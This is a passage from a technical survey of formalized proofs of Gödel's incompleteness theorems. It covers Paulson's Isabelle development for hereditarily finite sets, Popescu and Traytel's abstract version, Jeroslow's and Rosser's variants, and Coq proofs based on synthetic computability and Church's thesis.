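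The proof requires substitution inside Pr. HF must be able to show that if a formula with free variables has a proof, so does the same formula with coded terms in their place. Świerczkowski's proof system has a substitution rule. Paulson had left it out because it follows from the other rules, but then found that repeating that derivation inside HF for arbitrary proofs would be infeasible. He added the rule to the definition of Pr, where it is harmless because it is redundant. He also lost weeks over the phrase "constant term" in Świerczkowski's account of this step. There it refers to a variable whose value is the code of a constant term, although the phrase would normally mean a term without variables.

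### One lemma of the internal proof

Paulson shortens the induction on formulas by rewriting every Σ formula so that its only atomic parts have the form x∈y, where x and y are variables. The only base case is then to show that if x∈y, HF proves the corresponding sentence about names of x and y. Świerczkowski derives this from a similar statement about x=y, which many published proofs justify by saying that equal objects have equal names. That holds for numerals but not for QR. Paulson instead uses the earlier induction on ∈ and ⊆, this time carried out inside HF.

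The notation [s∈t] stands for ⟨⟨0,0⟩,s,t⟩, the code of the sentence that puts ∈ between the terms coded by s and t, and [s⊆t] stands for the code of the same sentence with ⊆ in place of ∈.

*Lemma.* HF proves that if QR(x,s) and QR(y,t), then

(a) x∈y → Pr([s∈t]), and
(b) x⊆y → Pr([s⊆t]).

The proof is by induction on the total number of steps it takes to build s and t. For (a), we consider the last step in building t.

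- If t codes 0, then y is 0 and x∈y is false, so there is nothing to prove.
- Otherwise t codes a term t₁◁t₂, and y is y₁◁y₂, where t₁ and t₂ name y₁ and y₂. If x∈y, then x∈y₁ or x=y₂. If x∈y₁, the induction hypothesis gives a proof of s∈t₁, and one more step gives s∈t₁◁t₂. If x=y₂, then x⊆y₂ and y₂⊆x. The induction hypothesis for (b) gives proofs of s⊆t₂ and t₂⊆s, hence of s=t₂, and so of s∈t₁◁t₂.

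For (b), consider the last step in building s.

- If s codes 0, then HF proves 0⊆t whatever t is.
- Otherwise s codes a term s₁◁s₂, and x is x₁◁x₂. If x⊆y, then x₁⊆y and x₂∈y. The induction hypothesis gives proofs of s₁⊆t and s₂∈t, and these combine into a proof of s₁◁s₂⊆t.

Each "one more step" relies on a general law that HF proves, such as u∈v → u∈v◁w. D1 turns this law into a theorem about Pr, and substitution inside Pr replaces the variables with the coded terms. D2 then derives the provability of u∈v◁w from the provability of u∈v for those terms.

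As a check, let x and y both be {0,1}, with s coding (0◁0)◁1 and t coding (0◁1)◁0. Since x⊆y and y⊆x, the lemma gives proofs of both inclusions, so HF proves that it can prove the two terms equal, which is all a standard name was needed for.

The argument takes half a page on paper but took nearly 340 lines in HF, partly because the induction formula begins with eight universal quantifiers, and Paulson had to choose a value for each one every time he used the induction hypothesis.

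The remaining cases of the induction on formulas follow the pattern from arithmetic, with names in place of numerals. For example, the proof for "for every x in y" works through the name of y one ◁ at a time. George Boolos called this case delicate. Paulson simplified it by requiring that y not occur in the formula after the quantifier, a condition that Świerczkowski does not impose.

The second theorem took about 20 lines once Paulson had proved D1 to D3. He derived it directly and did not prove Löb's theorem. Bailitis (2024) added Löb's theorem to the Isabelle development in slightly more than 100 lines, as part of *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, a bachelor's thesis mostly about Coq. The addition was this short because Paulson had already proved the diagonal lemma and D1 to D3 for an actual provability predicate.

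### Lines, months and mistakes

Paulson did the work in about a year, in the time that teaching and administration left him.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The theory of HF sets in Isabelle's own logic | 2 weeks |
| From the syntax of HF to D1 and its converse | 5 months |
| From there to the first theorem, mostly uniqueness proofs | 2 months |
| The second theorem | 4 months |

The proof of the first theorem takes about 7,700 lines and that of the second about 4,600, not counting 2,700 lines for the theory of HF sets in Isabelle. Before Paulson tidied up the proof, it had 17,000 lines, including thousands from abandoned attempts.

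Paulson estimates the de Bruijn factor at 12. A comparison with a textbook's thirteen-line proof would suggest a much higher figure, but Świerczkowski's text already spells out so much. The derivations inside HF contributed most to the length, while the lemma on names, the most original part, is a small fraction of the whole. Most of the work on the second theorem went into showing that coded operations behave as expected.

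Besides the missing order on sets, Paulson found smaller slips in Świerczkowski's text:

- One of the logical axioms, which helps to fix the meaning of "or", contains "and", which Świerczkowski defines in terms of "or". Paulson replaced it with nested implications.
- The text counts a formula as Σ if it is provably equivalent to one in the restricted form, but omits the condition that the restricted formula have no extra free variables.
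- It does not clearly state that t∈u and t=u are Σ formulas when t and u are compound terms, and the proof is far from obvious.
- It devotes pages to substituting expressions like Q(x), although HF has no such terms. This belongs to the mistake about dotted variables that Boolos also made.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, and Paulson makes these remarks to show how complicated the material is, not to criticize. But the last mistake and the missing order are both in the proof of D3, the part that textbooks most often leave to the reader.

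Paulson concluded that developing number theory inside the object theory would have required far more work than the lack of standard names did. This was an estimate, because nobody had tried it by 2013. Saitou and Noguchi's later proof of the second theorem for arithmetic gives his view some support, because it simulates HF sets in arithmetic.

### The soundness assumption

Paulson's theorems hold for HF with one additional true axiom of the user's choice, which can be a conjunction of finitely many axioms. Both theorems assume that the theory is consistent, but this hypothesis is redundant because every axiom is true and Isabelle can therefore prove consistency. It is a little misleading to present the result as an improvement on Gödel's assumption of ω-consistency, since a theory whose axioms are all true is automatically ω-consistent.

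This assumption excludes some theories that the usual theorems cover, such as HF plus ¬Con(HF), which, like PA plus ¬Con(PA), is consistent but has a false axiom. Deriving the second theorem from D1, D2 and D3 does not require the axioms to be true, and Popescu and Traytel later removed the assumption.

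## Separating the argument from the coding, 1988 to 2021

Once Paulson had D1 to D3, he proved the second theorem in about 20 lines. Other researchers have studied this short part by itself, assuming the facts that take longer to prove. Some wrote programs that search for the argument. Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel instead worked out which facts each version of the argument needs.

### Programs that find the argument

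For *Automated proofs of Löb's theorem and Gödel's two incompleteness theorems*, Quaife (1988) gave a theorem prover called ITP the rules of K4, a modal logic. K4 consists of propositional logic together with D1, D2 and D3, and it treats □ as a bare symbol with no definition. ITP proved three statements:

- *Löb's theorem.* If K4 proves x ↔ (□x→y) and □y→y, it proves y.
- *First theorem.* If K4 proves x ↔ ¬□x and x, it proves ⊥.
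- *Second theorem.* If K4 proves x ↔ ¬□x and ¬□⊥, it proves ⊥.

The statement called the first theorem covers only half of Gödel's theorem, the unprovability of G. The other half, the unprovability of ¬G, does not follow from consistency and D1 to D3. If PA is consistent, then PA plus ¬Con(PA) is also consistent and satisfies D1 to D3, but it proves ¬G because it proves that every sentence is provable in it.

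The argument has to assume a sentence x that satisfies x ↔ ¬□x, because K4 does not guarantee that one exists. If we read □φ as φ, all the laws of K4 hold, but x ↔ ¬□x becomes x ↔ ¬x, which is never true. The incompleteness proof therefore needs the diagonal lemma to supply a sentence like G, in addition to D1 to D3.

Sieg and Field (2005), in *Automated search for Gödel's proofs*, gave their program the diagonal lemma as an axiom, along with the representability and derivability conditions. (Sieg had already mechanized parts of both proofs by 1981.) The program looks for proofs in ordinary first-order logic by working from the goal through definitions and lemmas. Only a few of its heuristics are specific to this subject, such as one for moving between the object theory and the metatheory. Using the general heuristics and two simple facts of algebra, the program also finds a proof that √2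 is irrational.

Sieg and Field describe verifying the conditions they assumed as the next step. A follow-up project, *Deepening the Automated Search for Gödel's Proofs*, set out to do this for representability, representing syntax as binary trees and coding the trees in set theory. This formal verification was still to be done by a person, in preparation for automating the verification of the conditions later.

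In *Towards Concise, Machine-discovered Proofs of Gödel's Two Incompleteness Theorems*, Malaby, Dragun and Licato (2020) used a system called MATR, in which many small programs add steps to a shared partial proof. They assumed D1 to D3 for PA and supplied several intermediate statements and the outlines of three subproofs. The search then finished in four rounds. MATR's proof was shorter than their sketch because it reused part of the first theorem's proof in the second and skipped three of the intermediate statements.

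D1 caused trouble because it applies to every theorem, including those it produces, so from φ it gives □φ, then □□φ, and so on. When Malaby and colleagues gave it to the prover as an ordinary axiom, a step that had taken 97 clauses did not finish within a limit of 2,000. They replaced the axiom with a small program that only works backwards, from the goal of proving □φ to the goal of proving φ.

Goré and Kelly, in *Automated Proof Search in Gödel-Löb Provability Logic*, avoid such runaway searches for the modal logic GL. Their search always ends, so a computer can decide whether any given modal formula follows from GL's axioms. One of these axioms is Löb's theorem, □(□A→A)→□A. Substituting ⊥ for A gives □¬□⊥→□⊥, the second incompleteness theorem in the form that T itself can prove. Computers could find the short argument by 1988, but none of these programs proved a derivability condition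 for an actual theory.

### A logic with the details left open

Popescu and Traytel used Isabelle to prove both theorems for a logic that they specify only in part. They published a first version in 2019 and a longer one in 2021. Harrison had earlier checked abstract versions of both theorems in a simple prover, but their work covers many more variants and does not fix the language.

Their logic leaves formulas undefined and assumes a substitution operation with a few general laws. One law, for example, is that replacing a variable that is not free leaves the formula unchanged. For this to hold strictly, formulas that differ only in the names of bound variables must count as the same formula. From this operation they derive simultaneous substitution, which replaces several variables at once. Putting y for x and then x for y does not exchange them in x<y, because the first step gives y<y.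 Their definition therefore goes through new variables, from x<y to u<v and then to y<x. It has to work for any number of variables and any choice of new ones, so its laws are laborious to prove.

The abstract proofs assume equally little about the coding. Numerals are some terms without variables, and each formula is assigned a numeral as its code. The proofs do not require different formulas to have different codes.

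There are also two provability relations, one for a basic theory such as Q and one for the theory T that extends it. This distinction makes it possible to prove that G is true even if T has false axioms, as long as the basic theory has none. It does not help with the second theorem.

Each theorem then assumes only what its proof uses. In this table, "self-substitution" means that the theory represents the function that substitutes a formula's own code into that formula, which is all the diagonal lemma requires.

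| Result | Required of T | Required of the coding |
|---|---|---|
| G is unprovable | Consistency | Self-substitution, D1 |
| First theorem, Gödel's version | ω-consistency | Self-substitution, proof relation |
| First theorem, Rosser's version | Consistency | Self-substitution, proof relation, negation, two facts about order |
| First theorem, shortcut | Consistency, classical logic | Self-substitution, D1, converse of D1 |
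| Second theorem, standard version | Consistency | Self-substitution, D1, D2, D3 |
| Second theorem, Jeroslow's version, corrected | Consistency | Computable functions, D1, stronger D3, two consequences of D1 and D2 |

Popescu and Traytel found that the literature omits a condition the proof relation must satisfy. Gödel's argument that ¬G is unprovable requires T to refute "n codes a proof of G" for every number n. If representability concerns only actual proofs, it does not guarantee this for numbers that code no proof. Popescu and Traytel call a representation clean if T refutes the formula for those numbers too. This holds automatically when a textbook defines the relation directly on numbers.

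The shortcut avoids treating proofs as objects. If T proves ¬G, it proves □G, and it then proves G by the converse of D1, which is that T proves φ whenever it proves □φ. But this converse is a strong assumption. It fails for PA plus ¬Con(PA), and Popescu and Traytel derive it only using ω-consistency or truth.

The second theorem needs only a predicate that obeys D1 to D3, without a proof relation or any facts about order. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) draws the same distinction on paper, on the grounds that computability theory explains the first theorem well while the second depends more on the modal laws of provability. Löb's theorem resembles the second theorem in this respect. Popescu and Traytel prove it, along with Tarski's theorem on truth, in their Isabelle files, *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness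 Theorems* (2026).

### Removing truth from Paulson's proof

Paulson's theorems apply to HF with one extra axiom, which must be true. To recover them, Popescu and Traytel only had to match Paulson's lemmas to their own assumptions. *From Abstract to Concrete Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2025), the part of the development that does this, proves D1, D2 and D3 in one line each by citing lemmas that Paulson had already proved.

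The abstract second theorem does not mention truth, so it should also cover consistent theories with false axioms. But Paulson's proof of D1 relied on the theorem that every true Σ sentence is provable. Paulson counts a sentence as Σ if the theory proves it equivalent to one in a restricted form, and under this definition the theorem fails for a theory such as HF plus ¬Con(HF). That theory refutes Con(HF), so it proves Con(HF) equivalent to the absurdity 0∈0, which is a Σ sentence. Con(HF) therefore also counts as Σ, but the theory does not prove it even though it is true.

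Popescu and Traytel copied Paulson's 12,300 lines and deleted the roughly 5,000 that referred to truth. They discarded the converse of D1, which the second theorem does not need. Where Paulson had argued that a sentence is true and hence provable, they derived the sentence in the calculus of HF. The new derivations were about as long as the deleted parts. The resulting proof is 12,800 lines long and covers every consistent theory that adds finitely many axioms to HF.

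Popescu and Traytel's version of the first theorem for HF still assumes that the axioms are true. To assume only that they are consistent, Popescu and Traytel would have to show that HF refutes every false statement of the form "p codes a proof of φ". Paulson's definitions do not guarantee this, because they use unbounded quantifiers. Popescu and Traytel are confident that the refutations exist but expect the proof to be very laborious.

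Paulson's work also led Popescu and Traytel to change their abstract theorems. They had assumed that the theory represents the substitution of any numeral n into a formula, with n itself as an input. In Paulson's development, the input is the code of the inserted term, which for a numeral n is usually not n. Both choices are reasonable, but they settled on self-substitution, which Paulson's lemmas provide and is enough for the diagonal lemma.

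### Jeroslow's attempt to do without D2

In 1973 Robert Jeroslow argued that the second theorem does not need D2. Instead of G, Jeroslow used a sentence J that is equivalent to the provability of its own negation, so T proves J ↔ □¬J. Suppose T also proves that J and ¬J are not both provable. The argument then runs:

1. T proves J → □¬J, by the choice of J.
2. T proves J → □J, because J is equivalent to a statement that something is provable, and D3 is about such statements.
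3. T therefore proves J → (□J ∧ □¬J), and hence ¬J.
4. By D1, T proves □¬J, and hence J. So T is inconsistent.

Step 2 is delicate because D3 gives □¬J → □□¬J, but the step must end in □J. J and □¬J are provably equivalent, but they are different formulas with different codes, and T may not prove that if one is provable, so is the other.

Jeroslow tried to make J literally a statement of provability by using formulas that work like names for numbers and a stronger D3 that covers these names. Popescu and Traytel found that a gap remains. To build the required sentence, one can insert the name of a formula into "the negation of x" and then insert the result into Pr, or combine "the negation of x" with Pr first and insert the name afterwards. The two results are equivalent but not identical, and Jeroslow's notation does not distinguish them, so the theorem does not follow from the stated assumptions.

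They give two repairs. The first adds actual function symbols for computable functions to the language, so that both constructions give the same formula. Smith does this in his textbook without comment but overlooks the need for the stronger D3. The second adds a rule: if T proves φ↔ψ, then T proves □φ→□ψ. This rule follows from D1 and D2.

Even the repaired theorem has a weaker conclusion than usual. It shows that T does not prove "no formula and its negation are both provable", the strongest of Kurahashi's three consistency statements. To show that T does not prove Con(T) itself, Popescu and Traytel add the condition that T proves (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ∧ψ), which also follows from D1 and D2. Then □J and □¬J give □(J∧¬J), and the rule for equivalent formulas turns this into □⊥.

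*Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) finds that with these two additions, ordinary D3 is enough. The rule for equivalent formulas supplies the inference from □□¬J to □J that step 2 lacked. So one can do without D2, but only by assuming two of its consequences. This hardly saves work for the usual predicates, since D2 is much easier to prove than D3.

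Jeroslow's notation also led Popescu and Traytel to make a mistake that Isabelle could not detect. Jeroslow used one symbol for both a computable function and the formula that represents it, and they confused the two when stating an assumption. Isabelle's automatic proof finder then produced a suspiciously strong diagonal lemma, in which a numeral was identical to the code of a formula containing it. The proof was correct, but no actual coding could satisfy the assumption. Any abstract theorem could have hypotheses that nothing satisfies, and the way to rule this out is to exhibit a theory that meets them.

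### Why Rosser's predicate escapes

Let □ᴿφ mean that some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, □ᴿφ is true for the same sentences φ as □φ, but T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, as explained earlier.

If φ counts as the negation of ¬φ, as in the version that Toshiyasu Arai studied in 1990, T also proves that no formula and its negation are both provable in Rosser's sense. Suppose □ᴿφ and □ᴿ¬φ both held. Each would require a proof with no smaller proof of the opposite sentence, but one of the two proofs would have the smaller code and so rule out the other. T can prove this without assuming its own consistency.

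By the second theorem, □ᴿ must violate one of the three conditions. It satisfies D1, because T can carry out the same finite check as in Rosser's proof of the first theorem. Arai and *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018) conclude that D2 and D3 cannot both hold. Either can fail, because T cannot rule out that a sentence and its negation both have proofs.

- *D2.* Suppose the proofs of φ→ψ and φ both come before any proof of the opposite sentence. Joining them gives a proof of ψ, but it has a larger code, and a proof of ¬ψ may come before it.
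- *D3.* □ᴿφ is a Σ1 sentence, so T proves □ᴿφ → □□ᴿφ, with the ordinary □ on the outside. D3 for Rosser's predicate requires □ᴿ there instead, and a proof of ¬□ᴿφ may come before the proof of □ᴿφ.

Which condition fails depends on the order in which the coding arranges proofs. Some orders preserve D2 and others preserve D3.

Jeroslow's argument further restricts Arai's version. Since T proves that J and ¬J are not both Rosser-provable, such a predicate cannot satisfy both D3 and the rule for equivalent formulas. If it satisfies D3, then T proves some sentences φ and ψ equivalent but does not prove □ᴿφ→□ᴿψ.

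### Where the lines went

This abstraction may move the work rather than reduce it, because anyone who wants the theorem for a particular theory still has to prove the conditions for that theory. We can check this with Popescu and Traytel's line counts.

| Part of the development | Lines |
|---|---|
| Syntax and deduction for an unspecified logic | 9,200 |
| Coding assumptions and the abstract theorems | 4,000 |
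| Robinson arithmetic | 1,600 |
| HF with true extra axioms | 400, on top of Paulson's 12,300 |
| HF with any consistent extra axioms | 12,800 |

The objection is correct about the work a first proof requires. The 400-line instance is short because Paulson had already done that work, and where Popescu and Traytel could not simply reuse it, they needed slightly more lines than he had. The instance for Robinson arithmetic (Q) covers only the general laws of logic and order. It does not establish representability, so it does not yield an incompleteness theorem for Q. Popescu and Traytel acknowledge that applying the framework easily to many logics will require reusable constructions as well as reusable theorems.

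The abstract layer is more useful for checking and changing a proof than for saving work. It showed that the second theorem does not depend on truth, so Popescu and Traytel knew which of Paulson's lemmas to replace, and it exposed the gap in Jeroslow's argument. Saitou and Noguchi later used a similar abstract notion of provability in Lean. But the part it lets people reuse was already short, and it does not make D2 or D3 easier to prove.

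## Replacing coding by computability in Coq, 2021 to 2024

Popescu and Traytel left the proof of representability to anyone applying their theorems. From 2021, researchers at Saarland University did much of this work with less coding, at least for the first theorem. They used Coq's own functions in place of Shankar's Lisp programs and O'Connor's primitive recursive functions.

### Functions that are already programs

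Coq's type theory is constructive, so without extra axioms, anyone who defines a function in it also provides a way to compute it. For example, a user cannot define a function as "1 if program x eventually stops, and 0 otherwise" without a method for telling which. Synthetic computability, an approach that goes back to Fred Richman and Andrej Bauer, takes advantage of this by defining the basic notions without a machine model:

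- A property is decidable if some function returns "true" for the objects that have it and "false" for all others.
- A property is enumerable if some function on the natural numbers lists exactly the objects that have it.

A Coq function that lists the theorems of PA is then enough to show that they are enumerable. O'Connor also had to prove that operations on codes, such as substitution, are primitive recursive.

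The claim that every function definable in Coq is computable is made about Coq from outside the system. Kirst and Peters, in *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears*, are confident that it holds for Coq's exact type theory, but note that nobody has proved it formally. It cannot be proved within Coq, because Coq stays consistent when one adds classical axioms that provide a "decider" for every property. For the same reason, nobody can prove in Coq without added axioms that a problem is undecidable. Instead, one can prove that a decider for the problem would give a decider for the halting problem, or assume an axiom that rules out uncomputable functions.

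### Equations as sentences

Kirst and Hermes (2023), in *Synthetic Undecidability and Incompleteness of First-Order Axiom Systems in Coq*, took the first option. If a theory is consistent and complete, a program can decide which sentences the theory proves. Like Shankar's program Theorem, this program goes through all proofs until it finds one of φ or of ¬φ, and completeness guarantees that it will. A consistent theory that can express an undecidable problem is therefore incomplete.

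For PA they chose Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers (here, natural numbers). The equation x² = 2y²+1, for example, becomes the sentence

∃x∃y (x·x = S(S(0))·(y·y) + S(0)).

If an equation has a solution, even a fragment of Robinson arithmetic Q proves the sentence saying so, by calculating both sides. Conversely, if PA proves that sentence, it is true, because the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms. A decider for provability in PA would therefore decide which equations have solutions. The translation is simple and needs no Gödel numbers for formulas or proofs, because the problem is already about sums and products.

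The difficult part is showing that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable, and Kirst and Hermes took this result from an existing Coq library. Dominique Larchey-Wendling and Yannick Forster had already mechanized the DPRM theorem, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich. The theorem states that for every enumerable set of numbers, there is a polynomial equation with a parameter that has a solution exactly when the parameter is in the set. Larchey-Wendling and Forster still had to express computation in arithmetic, but they could do so in the metatheory and for a different purpose.

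Kirst and Hermes treat set theory similarly, starting from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings. They also point out that such a reduction always proves the target theory consistent. Some equation has no solution, so PA does not prove the corresponding sentence, whereas an inconsistent theory would prove it. If PA is consistent, then by the second theorem it cannot carry out the reduction for itself. Coq can, because it can prove that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms. A shorter version from 2021 used the law of excluded middle for PA, and the 2023 version avoids this by translating classical proofs into constructive ones.

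The resulting incompleteness theorem is weaker than O'Connor's in three ways:

- It applies only to theories whose axioms are true of the natural numbers.
- It does not produce a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes.
- It shows only that a complete theory would provide a decider for the halting problem, which plain Coq cannot refute.

### The axiom and its cost

Kirst and Peters removed all three limitations by assuming a form of Church's thesis as an axiom. Church's thesis here states that every function from numbers to numbers is computable. Kirst and Peters use a version for partial functions, which may return no value for some inputs. Since Coq functions always finish, they represent a partial function as one with a step limit, where f(x,n) is the value if the computation finds it within n steps, and otherwise nothing. Their axiom is that there is a universal partial function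 Θ, meaning that every partial function f on the natural numbers has a code c such that Θ, given c and x, returns f(x) whenever f(x) has a value, and otherwise returns nothing.

The abstract theorem holds for any such function Θ. For Q, Kirst and Peters take Θ to be an interpreter for the μ-recursive functions, a standard model of computation that adds unbounded search to the primitive recursive functions.

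Church's thesis conflicts with ordinary mathematics. Excluded middle implies that every program either stops or does not. A weak axiom of choice turns this into a function that decides whether each program stops, and Church's thesis would make that function computable, which is impossible. Forster (2020), in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory*, explains that Coq is unusual in not proving even the weak choice axiom. Excluded middle alone might therefore be compatible with Church's thesis in Coq.

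Bailitis reports that in 2024 there was still no proof that Church's thesis is consistent with Coq's exact type theory. Andrew Swan and Taichi Uemura had proved it consistent with a closely related one, and Forster thought their proof could probably be adapted. The theorems depend on this plausible axiom, which O'Connor's proof does not need. Bailitis argues that the axiom mainly saves labour. One could instead prove that each function in question is μ-recursive, but the proofs would be longer and the theorem statements more complicated.

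### Kleene's two arguments

According to *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* (Peters 2022), the bachelor's thesis behind the joint paper, Stephen Kleene proved incompleteness from computability in 1936 and found a stronger but much less well-known version in 1951.

For the weaker argument, suppose that for every program x there is a sentence H(x) that a theory T proves exactly when x stops on its own code. Let s(x) search for a proof of H(x) or of ¬H(x), and let c be a program that stops on input x exactly when s(x) finds a proof of ¬H(x). If s(c) finds a proof of H(c), then c stops on its own code, so s(c) has found a proof of ¬H(c). If s(c) finds a proof of ¬H(c), then c stops on its own code, so T also proves H(c). Both cases contradict the consistency of T, so the search never ends, and T neither proves nor refutes H(c).

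This gives a specific undecidable sentence, but T must not prove that a program stops when it runs forever. This requirement excludes theories such as PA plus ¬Con(PA).

Kleene's stronger argument uses programs that return 1 or 0 on their own code. It requires sentences R(x) such that

- if x returns 1 on its own code, T proves R(x), and
- if x returns 0 on its own code, T proves ¬R(x).

The two conditions do not restrict what T proves about the remaining programs. They only require certain proofs to exist, and a proof in T is also a proof in every extension of T, so the conditions carry over even to extensions with false axioms. Let T′ be any consistent extension of T whose theorems are enumerable.

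1. Define s(x) by searching for a proof in T′ of R(x) or of ¬R(x). It returns 1 if it finds R(x) and 0 if it finds ¬R(x).
2. Let f(x) be 0 when s(x) is 1, and 1 when s(x) is 0. If s(x) has no value, neither does f(x). By Church's thesis, some program c computes f.
3. If s(c) is 1, then c returns 0 on its own code, so T′ proves ¬R(c). But T′ also proves R(c), because s found a proof of it.
4. If s(c) is 0, then c returns 1 on its own code, so T′ proves R(c). But s found a proof of ¬R(c).

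Since T′ is consistent, s(c) has no value, so T′ neither proves nor refutes R(c). T is therefore essentially incomplete. It is also essentially undecidable, because a decider for the theorems of T′ would give an s that always returns a value.

If R(x) expresses that the program x returns 1 on its own code, then R(c) expresses that a search finds a refutation of R(c) before a proof. Shankar's sentence U uses the same idea. But Kleene's argument gets the self-reference by running c on its own code, so it needs neither the diagonal lemma nor a formula about proofs.

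### Robinson arithmetic

It remains to find suitable sentences R(x) in Q. Kirst and Peters first assume a version of Church's thesis for Q: for every partial function f, there is a Σ1 formula φ(x,y) such that f(n) has the value m exactly when Q proves

∀y (φ(n,y) ↔ y=m).

Apply this to the function that runs program x on its own code, and let R(x) be φ(x,1). If x returns 1, Q proves R(x). If x returns 0, Q proves that φ(x,1) is equivalent to 1=0, so it refutes R(x).

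They then derive this assumption from Church's thesis for μ-recursive functions. By the DPRM theorem, there is an equation that has a solution exactly when f(x)=y, and whenever such an equation has a solution, Q proves that it does. But this does not guarantee that Q can prove the value is unique. O'Connor had solved a similar problem by requiring the smallest code. Kirst and Peters first combine the unknowns, so that ψ(x,y,k) expresses that k is a witness for the value y. They then require that any witness k′ for a value y′ with y′+k′ ≤ y+k has y′=y. Given two values that satisfy this condition, Q can compare the two sums. The condition on the pair with the larger sum applies to the other pair, so the values are equal.

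Q's weakness causes extra work even here. Q does not prove that addition is commutative, so "there is a k with y=x+k" and "there is a k with y=k+x" are different definitions of x≤y, and the proof uses both.

The strongest abstract theorem takes about 200 lines, and Kirst and Peters call this part of the mechanization "remarkably unremarkable". The instance for Q adds about 2,500 lines. Nearly half of these show that Q decides statements with bounded quantifiers and proves all true Σ1 sentences.

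O'Connor's proof of a similar theorem has about 45,000 lines, but the comparison is unfair because Kirst and Peters don't count the libraries they use. One supplies the DPRM theorem and another the syntax of first-order logic, with de Bruijn indices in place of the named variables that O'Connor regretted. They also use a tool by Mark Koch that lets a user construct derivations in the object theory with commands like Coq's own and displays variables by name. Kirst and Peters acknowledge that a realistic comparison would require replacing the DPRM theorem with a direct description of computation in arithmetic. This would be much easier to prove because it doesn't require reducing everything to a polynomial equation.

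### What Church's thesis says about provability

Kleene's argument does not construct a provability predicate, so it provides no starting point for proving the second theorem. Bailitis tried to extend Kirst and Peters's work to Löb's theorem, and began by using Church's thesis to obtain such a predicate.

The thesis distinguishes external and internal provability predicates. An external provability predicate satisfies D1, and it is sound if the converse of D1 also holds. An internal provability predicate is sound and also satisfies D2 and D3, so it can be used to reason about arbitrary proofs within T.

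Church's thesis readily provides the external kind. If T is Σ1-sound, has enumerable axioms and includes Q, a Coq function lists its theorems. Church's thesis then gives a Σ1 formula P(x) that T proves exactly when x is the code of one of these theorems. This does not require defining "is a formula" or "is a proof" in arithmetic.

The proof of the diagonal lemma is equally short. On paper, it needs a formula for the function d, which substitutes a formula's own code into that formula. In Coq, d is an ordinary function, and Church's thesis supplies the formula for it. Any coding works as long as decoding reverses it. Tarski's theorem follows, because a formula True(x) that defined truth would give a sentence G equivalent to ¬True(⌜G⌝). Applying the lemma to ¬P(x) gives the first incompleteness theorem for Σ1-sound theories.

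Bailitis assumes only that T is consistent. The proof uses a formula S(x) such that T proves S(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ, and refutes S(⌜φ⌝) whenever it refutes φ. Let G be equivalent to ¬S(⌜G⌝). If T proves G, it proves S(⌜G⌝) by the choice of S and ¬S(⌜G⌝) by the equivalence. If T refutes G, it refutes S(⌜G⌝) by the choice of S and proves S(⌜G⌝) by the equivalence. A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes G.

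But T also refutes ⊥, so it proves ¬S(⌜⊥⌝). If we read S as provability, T proves its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem therefore fails for S, as it does for Rosser's predicate.

### Why the second theorem needs more

Perhaps S is just a bad choice, and another formula obtained from Church's thesis would work. Bailitis rules out a general proof of this kind with a modification due to Andrzej Mostowski. Suppose Prf(w,x) satisfies the external requirement on a proof relation: T proves φ exactly when there is a number n for which T proves Prf(n,⌜φ⌝). Define

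Prfᴹ(w,x) as Prf(w,x) ∧ x≠⌜⊥⌝.

If T is consistent and includes Q, the new relation Prfᴹ also satisfies the external requirement, because T does not prove ⊥. But T trivially proves that nothing is a proof of ⊥ in the new sense. No correct argument for the second theorem can therefore use only the external requirement, because the same argument would apply to Prfᴹ, where the conclusion is false. The modified predicate fails D2, since φ→⊥ and φ can both be provable in its sense, while ⊥ never is.

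Georg Kreisel had found a similar problem in 1953, when Henkin's question about sentences equivalent to their own provability was still open. He constructed two external predicates, one for which such sentences are provable and one for which they are independent.

The difficulty is that Church's thesis describes a formula only at numerals. For the function that adds 1, the axiom gives a formula φ(x,y) such that Q proves φ(0,1), φ(1,2), φ(2,3) and so on, but Q may not prove ∀x φ(x,S(x)). One can write y=S(x) instead, but there is no such easy replacement for the function that joins two lists.

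D2 requires this kind of general statement because T must prove that any proof w of φ→ψ and any proof v of φ can be joined into a proof of ψ. Here w and v are variables, so it is not enough to establish how the joining formula behaves at each pair of numerals.

Bailitis expects that stronger representations would work. T would have to prove that each function has exactly one value for every input and satisfies its recursion equations. Deriving these equations inside PA seemed too much for a bachelor's thesis.

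### Adding lists to arithmetic

Bailitis instead added the required operations to the language of arithmetic:

- the empty list, and the operation that puts an element in front of a list,
- joining two lists, the length of a list, and its entry at a given position,
- an operation that takes the codes of φ and ψ to the code of φ→ψ,
- a predicate for being the code of an axiom.

The new axioms about lists hold for all values of their variables, not only for numerals. One axiom is that the length of two lists joined together is the sum of their lengths. A proof is then a nonempty list in which every entry is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries by modus ponens, the rule that derives ψ from φ→ψ and φ. To make this definition possible, Bailitis set up a proof system with modus ponens as its only rule and showed that it proves the same formulas as the more convenient system in the Coq library.

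For D2, one joins w, v and the one-element list containing the code of ψ. One must then show that every entry of the result is justified, which took more than twenty lemmas about addition, order and lists, some of them proved by induction inside the theory. Bailitis thinks the proof would probably have been impossible without Koch's tool. One of the files takes over half an hour to compile.

D1 is usually derived from Σ1-completeness, but here it follows from D2 by induction on the actual proof of φ. If φ is an axiom, the list containing only its code is a proof. If φ follows by modus ponens, the theory proves that both premises are provable, by the induction hypothesis, so by D2 it also proves that φ is provable.

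D3 remains unproved for the new predicate. Bailitis's Coq proofs of Löb's theorem and the second theorem assume all three conditions, so they do not yet apply to it. The thesis proves Löb's theorem without assuming them only for Paulson's predicate, in Isabelle. The usual proof of D3 needs a function from numbers to the codes of their numerals, and the list operations do not provide one. Volker Halbach and Graham Leigh's 2024 textbook includes such a quotation function in the language from the start. Bailitis suggests doing the same, but expects that proving the required facts about substitution within the theory would still be laborious.

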